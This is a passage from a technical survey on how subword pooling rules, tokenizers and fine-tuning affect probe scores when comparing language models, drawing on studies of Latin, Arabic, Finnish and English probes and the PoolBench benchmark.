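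However, learned pooling makes the probe larger. The classifier alone has about 40,000 trainable parameters, and W₁ adds 768 × 50 = 38,400, for a total of about 77,000. With the LSTM, the total is about 330,000. If a score rises after a researcher switches from mean pooling to attention, attention may have produced better vectors, or the larger probe may have learned more of the task by itself.

Extra parameters alone probably don't explain why attention did well. The rule that joins the last two tokens is a partial check. It has no parameters of its own, but it doubles the length of the classifier's input, so the classifier also grows to about 77,000 parameters. It still scored lower on average than last-token pooling with both models. The LSTM is much larger than attention pooling but scored lower.

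The order was different for part-of-speech tagging, where the LSTM was among the best rules and attention was almost as bad as first-token pooling. Ács and colleagues suspect that the LSTM has too many parameters for the grammatical tasks, but that tagging is complex enough to need them. Tagging also provides more training examples, because every word in a sentence has a label. The best learned rule may therefore depend on the amount of data as well as on the models.

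A probe with learned pooling can still use token identity as a shortcut, because training can give a high attention weight to a token such as "ssa".

### Fine-tuned models and the case against pooling effects

Some researchers found the choice of pooling rule made no difference. Kondratyuk and Straka (2019), in *75 Languages, 1 Model*, trained mBERT to predict parts of speech, grammatical features, dictionary forms and syntax in 75 languages. They used the first token of each word and mention in a footnote that last-token, maximum and mean pooling were "not any better or worse". Kitaev and colleagues reported a similar result for their English parser, mentioned earlier. Neither paper gives figures for the comparison.

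Kitaev and colleagues' result is easy to reconcile with a pooling effect. Tokenizers split few English words, and the parser had two more attention layers after pooling, which could bring in information from neighbouring words. Kondratyuk and Straka's result is harder to explain, because they predicted the same kinds of grammatical features as Ács and colleagues, in languages that include Czech.

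The most likely explanation is that both parsers were fine-tuned. When a model is frozen, training changes only the probe, so information missing from the first token's vector stays missing. Fine-tuning also changes the model's attention weights, so a bidirectional model can learn to copy the ending of a word into whichever token the classifier reads. If this explanation is right, the probe of Ács and colleagues shows where the pretrained model stores the information, while a fine-tuned parser shows what the model can learn to do with a given token.

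*LAMB* (McCarthy, 2026) provides a partial test by fine-tuning 15 bidirectional models on Latin with first-token, last-token and attention pooling, using several training settings and random seeds. For part-of-speech tagging, it detected no overall effect of pooling and no sign that the effect differed between models. For grammatical features, it detected both an overall effect and differences between models. In each model's best setting, attention pooling worked best for eight models, last-token pooling for five and first-token pooling for two.

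McCarthy expected last-token pooling to make case and number easier, because Latin usually marks them at the end of a word, but the same features were easy or difficult whichever pooling rule he used. He suggests that fine-tuning may make a token's vector depend less on the token itself and more on its context. This agrees with the explanation above, but he did not run the same comparison with frozen models, so the role of fine-tuning is an inference.

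Fine-tuning may reduce the effect of pooling to a few percentage points. McCarthy cites results by Hudspeth and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned Latin models and tested them on texts unlike the training data. Accuracy on grammatical features averaged 80.2% with last-token pooling, 79.4% with first-token pooling and 77.6% with mean pooling. For named entities, last-token pooling was again best on average, but mean pooling was better with a tokenizer designed around Latin word structure. The choice of tokenizer can therefore change which pooling method is best, even after fine-tuning.

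Replacing probing with fine-tuning makes a comparison less sensitive to pooling but more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In McCarthy's experiments, the effect of these settings differed strongly between models. The settings that gave his own model its best score for named entities lowered another Latin model's score by nearly ten points.

### When fine-tuning in one language does not carry over

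In *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection*, Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023) found large pooling effects in a model they had fine-tuned. They trained XLM-RoBERTa large on English text to detect events by marking the words that report them, such as "attacked", and tested it in other languages. The table gives F1 scores on one of their datasets.

| Test language | First | Last | Mean | Attention |
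|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Arabic | 59.6 | 74.1 | 67.9 | 78.1 |
| Persian | 73.9 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| Korean | 75.9 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 79.1 |

In English, first-token, last-token and mean pooling gave almost the same probe results. In Arabic, first-token pooling was worst, because Arabic often attaches words such as "and" or "the" to the beginning of another word. The tokenizer splits the word for "and he attacked" into a token for "and" and a token for "he attacked", so first-token pooling keeps only the token for "and". In Korean, where word endings carry grammatical information, last-token pooling was worst.

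When Agarwal and colleagues trained and tested in the same language, the differences between pooling rules were much smaller. On one dataset, the gap between the best and worst rule in Arabic fell from 16.0 points after English training to 2.5 after Arabic training. On another, the gap in Korean fell from 25.0 to 3.3. These results are consistent with fine-tuning moving information to the token the classifier reads, but only for the kinds of words in the training data.

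In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues changed only which token the classifier read. They had trained the model on English with first-token pooling, but in the Arabic test they had it read the first token that overlapped with the word's stem (the part that carries its basic meaning). The score rose from 59.6 to 76.9 without further training. The model had represented the events well enough to detect many more of them, but the classifier had been reading the wrong tokens.

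Agarwal and colleagues also tested GigaBERT, a model for English and Arabic only. Its tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per Arabic event word, compared with 2.0 for XLM-RoBERTa's. With first-token pooling, GigaBERT led by 62.6 to 59.6, but with last-token pooling, XLM-RoBERTa led by 74.1 to 63.0. The choice of pooling rule changed GigaBERT's score by at most 3.9 points and XLM-RoBERTa's by up to 18.5. First-token pooling would hide XLM-RoBERTa's large advantage, because its tokenizer splits more of the words.

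The number of tokens per word does not by itself predict how much the choice of pooling rule matters. Polish event words averaged 2.1 tokens and Turkish ones 1.7, but the gap between the best and worst rules was 2.1 points in Polish and 11.6 in Turkish. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this is because Turkish endings vary little with the stem, so an ending's vector contains little information about the rest of the word, while the form of a Polish ending depends more on the stem. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

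### Characters against larger tokens

The largest reversal comes from models that split words into very different numbers of tokens. In *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020) trained two recurrent networks to translate Finnish into English, one reading single characters and the other reading byte-pair encoding tokens. They then froze both networks and trained probes on them. The table gives first-layer accuracy in percent for eight Finnish cases that mostly express location, on 200 test items.

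| Rule | Character model | Byte-pair model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24.0 | 48.4 |
| Last | 24.4 | 50.7 |
| Mean | 26.0 | 47.9 |
| Random LSTM | 81.6 | 30.7 |

The random LSTM combines the vectors in order, using random weights that are never trained. The byte-pair model led by 21.9 points with mean pooling, but the character model led by 50.9 points with the random LSTM. The standard errors of these differences are less than 5 points, so chance cannot explain the reversal.

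Tang and colleagues conclude that the character model spreads information about case over the whole word, so simple pooling cannot extract it. A simpler possible explanation is that an LSTM can preserve the order of the characters, which mean pooling discards. If each vector mainly identifies its own character, the probe may be inferring the case of "talossa" from its final letters, "s, s, a". Running the same LSTM on a fixed random vector for each letter would show how well it can infer case from spelling alone, but the study does not include this baseline.

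The byte-pair model's low score on part of speech is also reason to treat its other scores with caution. It reached only about 40%, while the character model reached over 90%. Tang and colleagues call this exceptionally low but found no error in their setup. An undetected fault, such as labels attached to the wrong tokens, could have lowered those other scores too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pooling can reverse a ranking, but weaker evidence about which of the two models represents case better.

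### Left-to-right models

All these experiments used models in which earlier tokens can receive information from later ones. Left-to-right models don't allow this, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that they combine a split word's tokens at its last token. First-token pooling should therefore do even worse on word endings in these models. Fine-tuning should not help, because the first token still cannot receive information from later ones. Mean pooling should fall between first-token and last-token pooling, since it mixes the last token's vector with less complete ones.

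There is little direct evidence on how large these differences are. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared first-token pooling, last-token pooling, mean pooling, and averaging over the whole sentence in eight large language models. The researchers placed each word in a short prompt, such as "This is a [word]", and chose mean pooling for their main experiments so that all tokens would contribute equally. They scored the pooling methods with adjusted mutual information, which measures how well two ways of grouping items agree, rather than by training a probe to predict a grammatical label.

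Li and Subramani trained such probes on many left-to-right models, but used only last-token pooling. In English, their linear probes for inflection were about 90 to 100% accurate at all layers. Accuracy for a word's dictionary form fell with depth, most steeply in bidirectional models such as BERT. The pooling rule could explain part of that difference, because BERT can keep information about the stem in a word's first token. Repeating the BERT experiments with first-token and mean pooling would show how much of the steeper fall remains.

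## Pooling when the label belongs to a whole passage

Many recent probes use labels that belong to whole texts, such as whether a review is positive, a comment is toxic or a reply is deceptive. The researcher then has to pool across the whole passage, usually with last-token, mean or attention pooling. As with single words, the choice can change which model scores highest.

### Which token comes last

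In a left-to-right model, only the last token's vector can include information from the whole passage, so it is an obvious choice, but the tokenizer determines which token comes last. A review that ends with "Never again!!" may end in the token "!!" for one model and in a second "!" for another. If the text stops at a rare word, the last token may be the whole word in one model and a fragment in the other. The vector also reflects the token itself and the model's prediction of what comes next, which may be a new sentence after a full stop or the rest of a word after a fragment.

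Truncating each passage after a fixed number of tokens makes the difference larger, because the cutoff usually falls at a different word for each tokenizer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead kept the first 120 words of each review, so Llama, Qwen and Gemma all received the same text.

Instruction-tuned models add a complication because developers train them on conversations in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers around each turn. If the input stops where the model would begin its reply, the last token is a double line break in Llama 3.1's template, a single line break after the word "model" in Gemma 2's, and part of a marker that closes the user's instruction in Mistral 7B's. Every passage given to one model ends in the same token, so the token's identity cannot reveal the label. But the token differs between model families,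 and its activations may carry different information in each. Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by using no template, although all three of their models were instruction-tuned.

Template tokens also affect mean pooling. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recognise high-stakes situations, such as a dam that might fail. Template tokens made up 53% of a training example, and the researchers left them out of the average because they diluted the signal. A shorter template would dilute it less. At the dataset's median length of 58 text tokens, a ten-token template would make up only 15% of an example. If a researcher averages over all tokens, part of the gap between two model families could come from the difference in template length.

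Even without a template, mean pooling gives split words extra weight. If a passage has T tokens, word j has mⱼ of them, and vⱼ is the average of that word's vectors, then

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T = Σⱼ (mⱼ / T) vⱼ

Mean pooling gives the last word of "The waiter was insufferable" a weight of 1/4 if each word is one token. If a tokenizer splits the last word into three tokens, its weight rises to 3/6. The extra weight probably helps a sentiment probe here, but it would probably hurt if the split word were the restaurant's name.

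### Nineteen rules on three models

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 pooling rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. (This is a different Agarwal from the one who led the event-detection study.) It tests every rule on each of 17 concepts, including sentiment, toxicity, academic tone and hedging, using a total of 37,693 English passages.

The score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen passage with the concept a higher score than a randomly chosen passage without it:

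AUROC = P(score(x⁺) > score(x⁻))

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the average over all concepts for six of the rules.

| Rule | Llama | Gemma | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four part-averages | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| Mean of each word's final token | 0.7665 | 0.7742 | 0.7657 | 0.7688 |
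| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7688 | 0.7752 | 0.7538 | 0.7659 |
| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
| First token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 |

First-token pooling is no better than guessing because the first token is a marker that comes before the text, so its vector contains nothing from the passage. The best rule averages 0.7799, compared with 0.7640 for last-token pooling. It also varies less across the three models, by 0.0078 compared with 0.0260.

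That difference in stability changes the comparison between models. Gemma leads Llama by 0.0078 with mean pooling but trails it by 0.0126 with last-token pooling. Llama leads Mistral by 0.0259 with last-token pooling, but that lead disappears with mean pooling. Agarwal estimates that differences between averages are reliable above about 0.015, so only the last-token gap between Llama and Mistral is reliable by that estimate.

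Mistral's low last-token score could come from an unhelpful final token, such as a word fragment. If that were the whole explanation, averaging the last 16 tokens should remove most of the gap, but Mistral still trails Llama by 0.0150 under that rule. The layer is another possible cause. The benchmark uses the layer where mean pooling works best for each model, which is Layer 31 in Llama and Layer 16 in Mistral, although both have 32 layers. Agarwal reports that scores at different layers correlate at 0.96 or more, but this correlation covers every combination of concept and rule. It therefore mostly shows that the same concepts are easy at different layers, and is only weak evidence that the rules keep the same order.

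Averaging only each word's final token comes closest to testing the effect of splitting, because it gives every word the same weight however many tokens the word has. It scored 0.0008 to 0.0019 below plain mean pooling, so the extra weight that mean pooling gives split words made almost no difference on average. This is plausible for English passages of several hundred tokens, where most words are a single token. On toxicity, where the passages are much shorter, it lowered Llama's score from 0.905 to 0.883 and Gemma's from 0.923 to 0.912, possibly because the earlier pieces of split words contain some of the evidence. The effect would probably be larger in a language like Finnish, but the benchmark has no such passages.

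### How far to trust the ranking

Agarwal used Llama's tokenizer to set the passage length for all three models, and most passages are 300 to 500 Llama tokens long. All three models therefore receive the same text, but it has a different number of tokens in each. A rule such as "the last 16 tokens" covers less text in a model that splits more words. If a passage was cut in the middle of a word, the cut fell on a token boundary for Llama but not necessarily for the others.

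Some rules did not work as their definitions suggest. One was supposed to average the words that a grammar parser connected, but the parser found no connections, so the rule gave the same results as plain mean pooling. Two other rules are both defined as the first token's vector, but they average 0.50 and 0.66.

There is a similar problem with the winning rule. It divides the passage into four equal parts, averages each part, and then averages the four results. For a passage of 400 tokens, this is

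¼ × (sum₁/100 + sum₂/100 + sum₃/100 + sum₄/100) = (sum of all tokens) / 400

which is exactly the plain mean. If the length isn't a multiple of four, the weights in a long passage still differ by only a few percent. Yet on Llama the rule scored 0.898 for sentiment, compared with 0.878 for plain mean pooling. The code may do something other than the definition describes, so the rule's first place is hard to interpret.

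The averages also include concepts that no rule could detect. Causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and density of negation all scored around 0.4, which is worse than guessing. The negative passages for these concepts are copies of the positive ones with the relevant words changed, so a probe trained on one copy may tend to mislabel the other in the test. A rule that scores less badly on such concepts gets a higher average without detecting anything. On Llama, the winning rule scored 0.445 on legal formality and last-token pooling scored 0.338. Without legal formality and hedging, last-token pooling would have the higher average on Llama, by about 0.007.

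For individual concepts, pooling matters far more than the averages suggest, and in both directions.

| Model and concept | Last token | Mean | Winning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sentiment | 0.934 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.834 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| Gemma, toxicity | 0.852 | 0.923 | 0.919 |
| Gemma, conditionality | 0.753 | 0.421 | 0.534 |

Agarwal writes that the winning rule beats last-token pooling by 0.042 to 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty. But in the table, last-token pooling beats the winning rule on two concepts in that group, sentiment and conditionality (whether a text contains conditions, such as "if" clauses). For conditionality, averaging the last four tokens worked even better, at 0.811. The probe may have detected how the passages end rather than whether they contain conditions.

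The choice of probe method mattered more than the choice of pooling rule. The main results use the difference of means, which subtracts the average vector of the negative passages from that of the positive ones and scores a new passage by how far it lies along the resulting direction. Averaged over all pooling rules, this method reached 0.737, while a variant from representation engineering reached 0.591. That gap is about nine times as large as the gap between the best pooling rule and last-token pooling.

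### A second result for sentiment

Sadeghi and Becker found a different pattern for sentiment. They probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it at 44% of each model's depth, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They also probed truthfulness, using 5,882 true and false answers to questions. The last two columns show the mean-pooling score minus the last-token score.

| Model | Last token, sentiment | Last token, truthfulness | Mean pooling, sentiment | Mean pooling, truthfulness |
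|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.983 | 0.957 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| Qwen | 0.968 | 0.957 | +0.015 | −0.007 |
| Gemma | 0.982 | 0.969 | +0.009 | −0.013 |

None of the differences for sentiment was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For truthfulness, mean pooling was significantly worse in Llama and Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that mean pooling doesn't harm sentiment probes because the evidence for sentiment is spread over the whole review.

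In PoolBench, by contrast, last-token pooling led by 0.056 for sentiment on the base version of the same Llama model. The passages there were longer film reviews, and the vectors came from Llama's last layer instead of its middle. The probes were also different. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the difference of means for how much the vectors vary within each class:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean vectors of the two classes, Σ is the within-class covariance, and λ controls the strength of the adjustment. With a very large λ, w points in the same direction as the plain difference of means. The best adjusted probes reached 0.96 to 0.98 in all three models, while the plain difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Any of these differences could explain why the two studies disagree. PoolBench tested its rules at three layers per model and with four ways of building the probe, but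 it did not include the adjusted probe and used the same film reviews throughout.

### Where the evidence is in the text

Bajwa and Poesio give a clearer reason why the best pooling rule varies. A reader often needs the whole conversation to decide whether it is high-stakes. On conversations unlike the training data, logistic regression scored 0.774 with mean pooling and about 0.69 with last-token pooling.

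For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, the order was reversed. The replies in that dataset differ only near the end, as in "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" and "… in Kyrgyzstan". The last token comes just after the decisive word and can include information from it, while mean pooling dilutes that information by averaging over the shared beginning as well. Last-token pooling gave the best score on new data (0.879), and the two probes with mean pooling came last.

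An attention probe applies learned pooling to a whole passage, so it can try to learn where the evidence is. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a version in which a token's weight αₜ also depends on its position t. With one set of weights, it calculates

αₜ = exp(q · hₜ + bt) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ + bs)

score = Σₜ αₜ (u · hₜ)

Training adjusts three parameters: q determines which tokens receive attention, u turns their vectors into a score, and b favours tokens near the beginning or the end. The probe can have several sets of these parameters, called heads, and add up their results. If b is extremely large, nearly all the weight goes to the last token, and if q and b are zero, the result is mean pooling.

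EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models. Mean pooling did better than last-token pooling on one collection of datasets and worse on another, and the attention probes mostly matched whichever was better. With eight heads they usually beat mean pooling, but with one head the results were mixed. On the collection that favoured the last token, they were not clearly better than last-token pooling, even though they can imitate it. Training therefore doesn't always find the best weights, and in a comparison between families, it might find them more often for one model than for another.

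Attention probes are also larger, which raises the same concern as learned pooling for words. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and a yes-or-no label, an attention probe with eight heads has about 65,500 trainable weights, while a linear probe on a pooled vector has 4,096.

### Consequences for comparing families

The two studies disagree about the same concept in nearly the same Llama model, so a researcher cannot pick a pooling rule for sentiment from a benchmark and assume that it works equally well for every model family. The best rule for a model depends at least partly on the texts, and probably also on the layer and the type of probe.

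In Sadeghi and Becker's results, the gap between Llama and Qwen depends slightly on the pooling method. Llama leads Qwen on sentiment by 0.015 with last-token pooling and by 0.006 with mean pooling. On truthfulness, the two are equal with last-token pooling, but Qwen leads by 0.009 with mean pooling. These shifts are small enough that they could be chance. They are also smaller than the 0.02 to 0.03 shifts in PoolBench's averages, perhaps because Sadeghi and Becker truncated reviews by word count and probed all models at the same relative depth.

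A much larger gap between model families can still be misleading if the probe is poorly suited to one of them. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, Gemma scored only 0.631 on sentiment with last-token pooling and the plain difference of means, which would suggest that it barely encoded the concept. The adjusted probe scored about 0.98 on the same vectors, level with Llama.

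## Comparing models that share a tokenizer with models that do not

A gap between two models' probe scores can come from their weights, their tokenizers, the label alignment, the pooling rule or the choice of layer. Most of these differ at once between model families such as Llama and Gemma. Models that share a tokenizer differ in fewer of these ways, so the cause of a gap is easier to find.

### The score as a function of five inputs

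If the sentences, labels and classifier stay fixed, a probe's score depends on five things:

S = S(M, T, A, P, ℓ)

M stands for the model's trained weights, T for its tokenizer, A for the alignment procedure, P for the pooling rule and ℓ for the layer. If the researcher uses the same alignment procedure and pooling rule for both models, the gap between them is

S(M₁, T₁, A, P, ℓ₁) − S(M₂, T₂, A, P, ℓ₂)

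Belinkov's notation combines M and T into one symbol. Separating them helps because T₁ and T₂ are equal in a shared-tokenizer suite, which is a set of models or training checkpoints that all use the same tokenizer. A well-known example is the Pythia suite, published by EleutherAI. It includes models of several sizes and checkpoints, which are copies of each model from different points in its training.

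Two Pythia models share a tokenizer, so they split a text into the same tokens. Aligning labels with tokens requires only the text, the labels and the tokens, not the model's weights, so any given alignment procedure assigns the same labels to the tokens for both models.

| | Sizes in one suite | Checkpoints of one model | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sequences | same | same | usually different |
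| Which words are split | same | same | usually different |
| Dropped or mislabelled words | same | same | may differ |
| Labels that token identity gives away | same | same | usually different |
| Vector length and number of layers | different | same | usually different |
| Layer at which split words are assembled | may differ | may differ | may differ |
| Training text | usually same | more at later checkpoints | different |

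To see how splitting affects the gap, suppose that a share r of the test words is split, and that the probe has accuracy w on whole words and s on split words. Its score is

S = (1 − r)w + rs

and the gap between two models is

S₁ − S₂ = (1 − r̄)(w₁ − w₂) + r̄(s₁ − s₂) − (r₁ − r₂)(w̄ − s̄)

where a bar marks the average of the two models' values. The last term shows how much of the gap comes from one tokenizer splitting more words than the other. It is zero in a shared-tokenizer suite. The table gives two invented comparisons with the same scores.

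| Comparison | Model | Words split | Accuracy on whole words | Accuracy on split words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokenizer | 1 | 40% | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Shared tokenizer | 2 | 40% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Different tokenizers | 1 | 20% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Different tokenizers | 2 | 60% | 90% | 70% | 78% |

When the models share a tokenizer, the same words are split for both, and the eight-point gap comes from one probe doing better than the other on those words. If the tokenizers differ, the two probes match each other on split words and on unsplit words, and the whole gap comes from one tokenizer splitting a larger share of the words.

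Two tokenizers that split equal shares of words may still not be comparable, because they may split different words. The averages w₁ and w₂ then describe different sets of words, one of which may be harder. When models share a tokenizer, both averages cover the same words, so the researcher can also compare the probes word by word.

Alignment errors are the same for both models in a suite, but they don't cancel out completely. Suppose that a share e of the test words has a random wrong label, and that a probe's mistakes spread evenly over the other classes. With c classes,

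measured gap = [1 − e × c / (c − 1)] × true gap

If 5% of the labels are wrong in a task with two classes, the measured gap between two models is 90% of the true gap. Shared errors of this kind make the models look more alike, but they don't change which one scores higher.

### What still differs within a suite

A shared tokenizer doesn't guarantee that a pooling rule suits both models equally well. The following difference measures how much the choice of rule affects the comparison:

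[S(M₁, last) − S(M₂, last)] − [S(M₁, mean) − S(M₂, mean)]

Even when two models receive identical tokens, the gap between their probe scores can differ between last-token and mean pooling. For example, a small model might leave information about the stem in a word's first token while a larger one moves it to the last token. Last-token pooling would then exaggerate the larger model's lead.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, all three Pythia models assembled two-token words by the same layer, while the larger of Meta's two OPT models needed three more layers than the smaller one. Smaller models therefore don't necessarily assemble split words later. A probe at Layer 8 would read assembled words in the smaller OPT model and partly assembled ones in the larger. Comparing the two OPT models at the same relative depth would largely remove this mismatch, but doing the same with the Pythia models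 would create one. All these models were fully trained, so the measurements don't show what happens early in training.

Models of different sizes also have vectors of different lengths. In Li and Subramani's English experiments, linear probes at the very start of the network identified a word's dictionary form with 84.0% accuracy in GPT-2 Small, 87.4% in GPT-2 Large and 90.6% in GPT-2 XL. All three models received the same tokens and had done little or no processing of the context at that point. Accuracy probably rose because their vectors have 768, 1,280 and 1,600 numbers respectively, and a longer vector gives a linear probe more weights for telling thousands of words apart. The rise is therefore probably not evidence that larger models encode more information about words.

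### What checkpoints show

Checkpoints of one model avoid this problem because their vectors have the same length. Li and Subramani probed checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on English words with last-token pooling. They also trained control probes on meaningless labels. Each word form received a random label that stayed the same wherever the form occurred, so a control probe could succeed only by memorising words. They subtracted its accuracy from that of the real probe:

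selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

For inflection, accuracy was high from the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly afterwards, while selectivity rose quickly and then levelled off. The Pythia checkpoints start at step 1 of about 143,000, when the weights are still almost random, so a high score at that point cannot reflect much knowledge of English grammar. A probe can still use token identity as a shortcut, even in a random network. This advantage is the same at every checkpoint in a suite, so it cannot create a gap between an early and a late checkpoint, but it can leave so little room for improvement that the real gap looks small.

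For dictionary forms, accuracy was highest at the early checkpoints and tended to fall with further training, while selectivity gradually increased. Both can happen if accuracy on the random labels falls faster than accuracy on the real ones. Li and Subramani suggest that the models move away from the surface identity of words as they train, which would make any label that depends on memorising words harder to predict. Accuracy alone would instead suggest that the models lose knowledge of words.

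These experiments do not settle whether early checkpoints assemble split words less well, because Li and Subramani did not report split and whole words separately. A researcher could test this at a fixed layer by comparing the improvement on each kind of word:

(s_late − s_early) − (w_late − w_early)

A positive result would mean that training helped the probe more on split words than on whole words. This could be because the model had learned to combine their tokens, but split words are also rarer, and a model may learn rare words later. The comparison would need split and whole words of similar frequency. It would also need more than one pooling rule, since an early checkpoint might represent part of the word in a token that last-token pooling leaves out.

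### Why model families are harder to compare

Models from different families usually differ in their tokenizers, training text, architecture, position encoding and length of training. These differences also affect one another. A model's weights depend on its tokenizer because the model learned from the tokens it produced:

M = train(N, C, D, T)

In a comparison across model families, the tokenizer has two effects. It determines how the probe's test words are split into tokens, and it influenced the weights each model learned in training. Testing only words that are a single token in both tokenizers can reduce the first effect but cannot remove the second.

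Li and Subramani's results show how much a comparison across model families can depend on the layer. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for the dictionary form of English words in three models, each with 32 layers, 4,096-dimensional vectors and rotary position encoding.

| Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0% | 86.5% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.4% | 79.6% | 74.9% |
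| OLMo 2 7B | 83.2% | 75.5% | 76.3% |

Pythia leads OLMo by 14.8 points at the start of the network and by 0.9 at the end. Better use of context cannot explain the gap at the start, so the possible explanations are the tokenizer, the starting vectors and the way the probe handles them. Li and Subramani probed six of their models before and after instruction tuning, which normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged. At the start of the network, four models' scores differed by at most 0.1 points on both dictionary form and inflection. The other two, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, changed by 4.0 and 3.1 points on dictionary form, so a shared tokenizer doesn't guarantee equal scores even at the start of the network.

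The probe itself may treat families differently. Li and Subramani used a ridge regression with the same penalty, λ = 0.01, for every model. Multiplying all of a model's vectors by a number k has the same effect on the predictions as changing the penalty to

λ / k²

A fixed penalty λ is weaker for a model with larger activations. The largest activations were around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and about 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. These occur in only a few dimensions of the vector, so the comparison doesn't apply to every dimension, but the same λ still doesn't constrain the two models' probes equally. Standardising the vectors or choosing λ separately for each model would reduce this difference.

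Li and Subramani argue that their main findings are robust to tokenization because accuracy changed with depth in much the same way in models with different tokenizers. This is good evidence for a pattern within each model but much weaker evidence for any ranking of the models, because differences in tokenization could change the ranking without changing the pattern. Li and Subramani also used starting vectors to complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to…". All the models did markedly better with the vectors of whole words than with the averaged vectors of their parts, so splitting words did affect the results at that stage.

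### Different families with one tokenizer, and the reverse

Other models from different developers also share a tokenizer, as Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Apertus do. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta reused GPT-2's tokenizer for OPT, and that MosaicML's MPT-7B-8k has the same tokenizer as Pythia. That tokenizer comes from GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model. In *How Does a Language-Specific Tokenizer Affect LLMs?*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) used TinyLlama, a small model that reuses Llama 2's tokenizer.

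Pairs of models that share a tokenizer, such as Pythia and MPT, allow a researcher to compare model families while keeping the word splits the same, but training text and architecture still differ. For instance, Pythia uses rotary position encoding and MPT uses ALiBi, so they may combine the pieces of a split word at different layers. Implementations of the same tokenizer can also differ, for example in whether they put a marker at the start of the text, so comparing the token sequences for the test sentences is safer than relying on the tokenizer's name.

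Meta changed Llama's tokenizer between generations, as Qwen's developers did with theirs. Llama's vocabulary grew from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,256 in Llama 3, and Meta also changed how the tokenizer handles characters outside that vocabulary. A study of Llama's improvement across generations would therefore have the same tokenizer confound as a comparison between Llama and Gemma. Similarly, Google's T5 has about 32,000 tokens, while its multilingual successor mT5 has about 250,000.

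Even a modified version of a single model can have a new tokenizer, because developers often add tokens when they adapt a model to another language. On Seo and colleagues' Korean test sentences, the tokenizer of Llama 2 7B produced an average of 325 tokens per sentence, and 48.6% of them came from characters it had to break into bytes. The tokenizer of Llama-2-ko-7b, a Korean adaptation of the same model, averaged only 129 tokens, and 1.0% of them came from such characters. If a probe scored higher on the Korean version, the reason could be the additional training, the new tokens or both.

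### Is the tokenizer a confound at all?

Whether to remove the tokenizer's effect from a comparison depends on the comparison's purpose. On one view, the tokenizer is part of the model, because developers choose it, the model learns to work with it, and nobody can use the released weights with another tokenizer without retraining. Removing its effect would then mean comparing two systems that don't exist.

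On the other view, the tokenizer is a nuisance, because most researchers want to explain a difference between models rather than just record it. If Pythia 6.9B scores higher than GPT-2 Small, they may want to know whether size or training text made it better. A gap caused by how Pythia's tokenizer splits words is not evidence about either. Altıntaş and colleagues make the corresponding point about tokenizer research. Comparing Qwen 3 with Llama 3 cannot show which tokenizer is better, because the models also differ in training data, length of training and architecture.

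The two views give answers to different questions.

| Question | Role of the tokenizer | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which released model makes Finnish case easiest to read? | part of the system | released models with their own tokenizers |
| Does a larger model encode case better? | nuisance | several sizes from one suite |
| Does further training improve the encoding? | nuisance | checkpoints of one model |
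| Do different training texts lead to different encodings? | nuisance | models that differ only in their training text |
| Does the tokenizer change what the model encodes? | object of study | models that differ only in their tokenizers |

Even if the tokenizer counts as part of the model, a comparison still has to control for pooling and alignment, because the researcher chooses those. For example, XLM-RoBERTa's separate start symbol is part of the released model, but the model's first-token score for Chinese parts of speech was low mainly because the researchers chose to read that symbol. A fair comparison of released systems would give each model a pooling rule that works well for it, chosen on data outside the test set.

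Holding the tokenizer fixed also has a drawback, because the effect of model size measured with one tokenizer may not be the same with another. If a suite's tokenizer cuts most Finnish words into many pieces, a larger model might score higher mainly because it is better at combining the pieces. The benefit of size could then be smaller with a tokenizer that left those words whole.

How much text each model should see in training also depends on which view one takes. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. If the extra text improves a model, someone who sees the tokenizer as part of the system can count the improvement as a benefit of the tokenizer. Someone who wants to know only how splitting the text affects the model's vectors would prefer equal amounts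 of text, but the models would then train for different numbers of steps. Altıntaş and colleagues chose equal tokens because they considered unequal training lengths the bigger problem.

### Probes on models that differ only in their tokenizers

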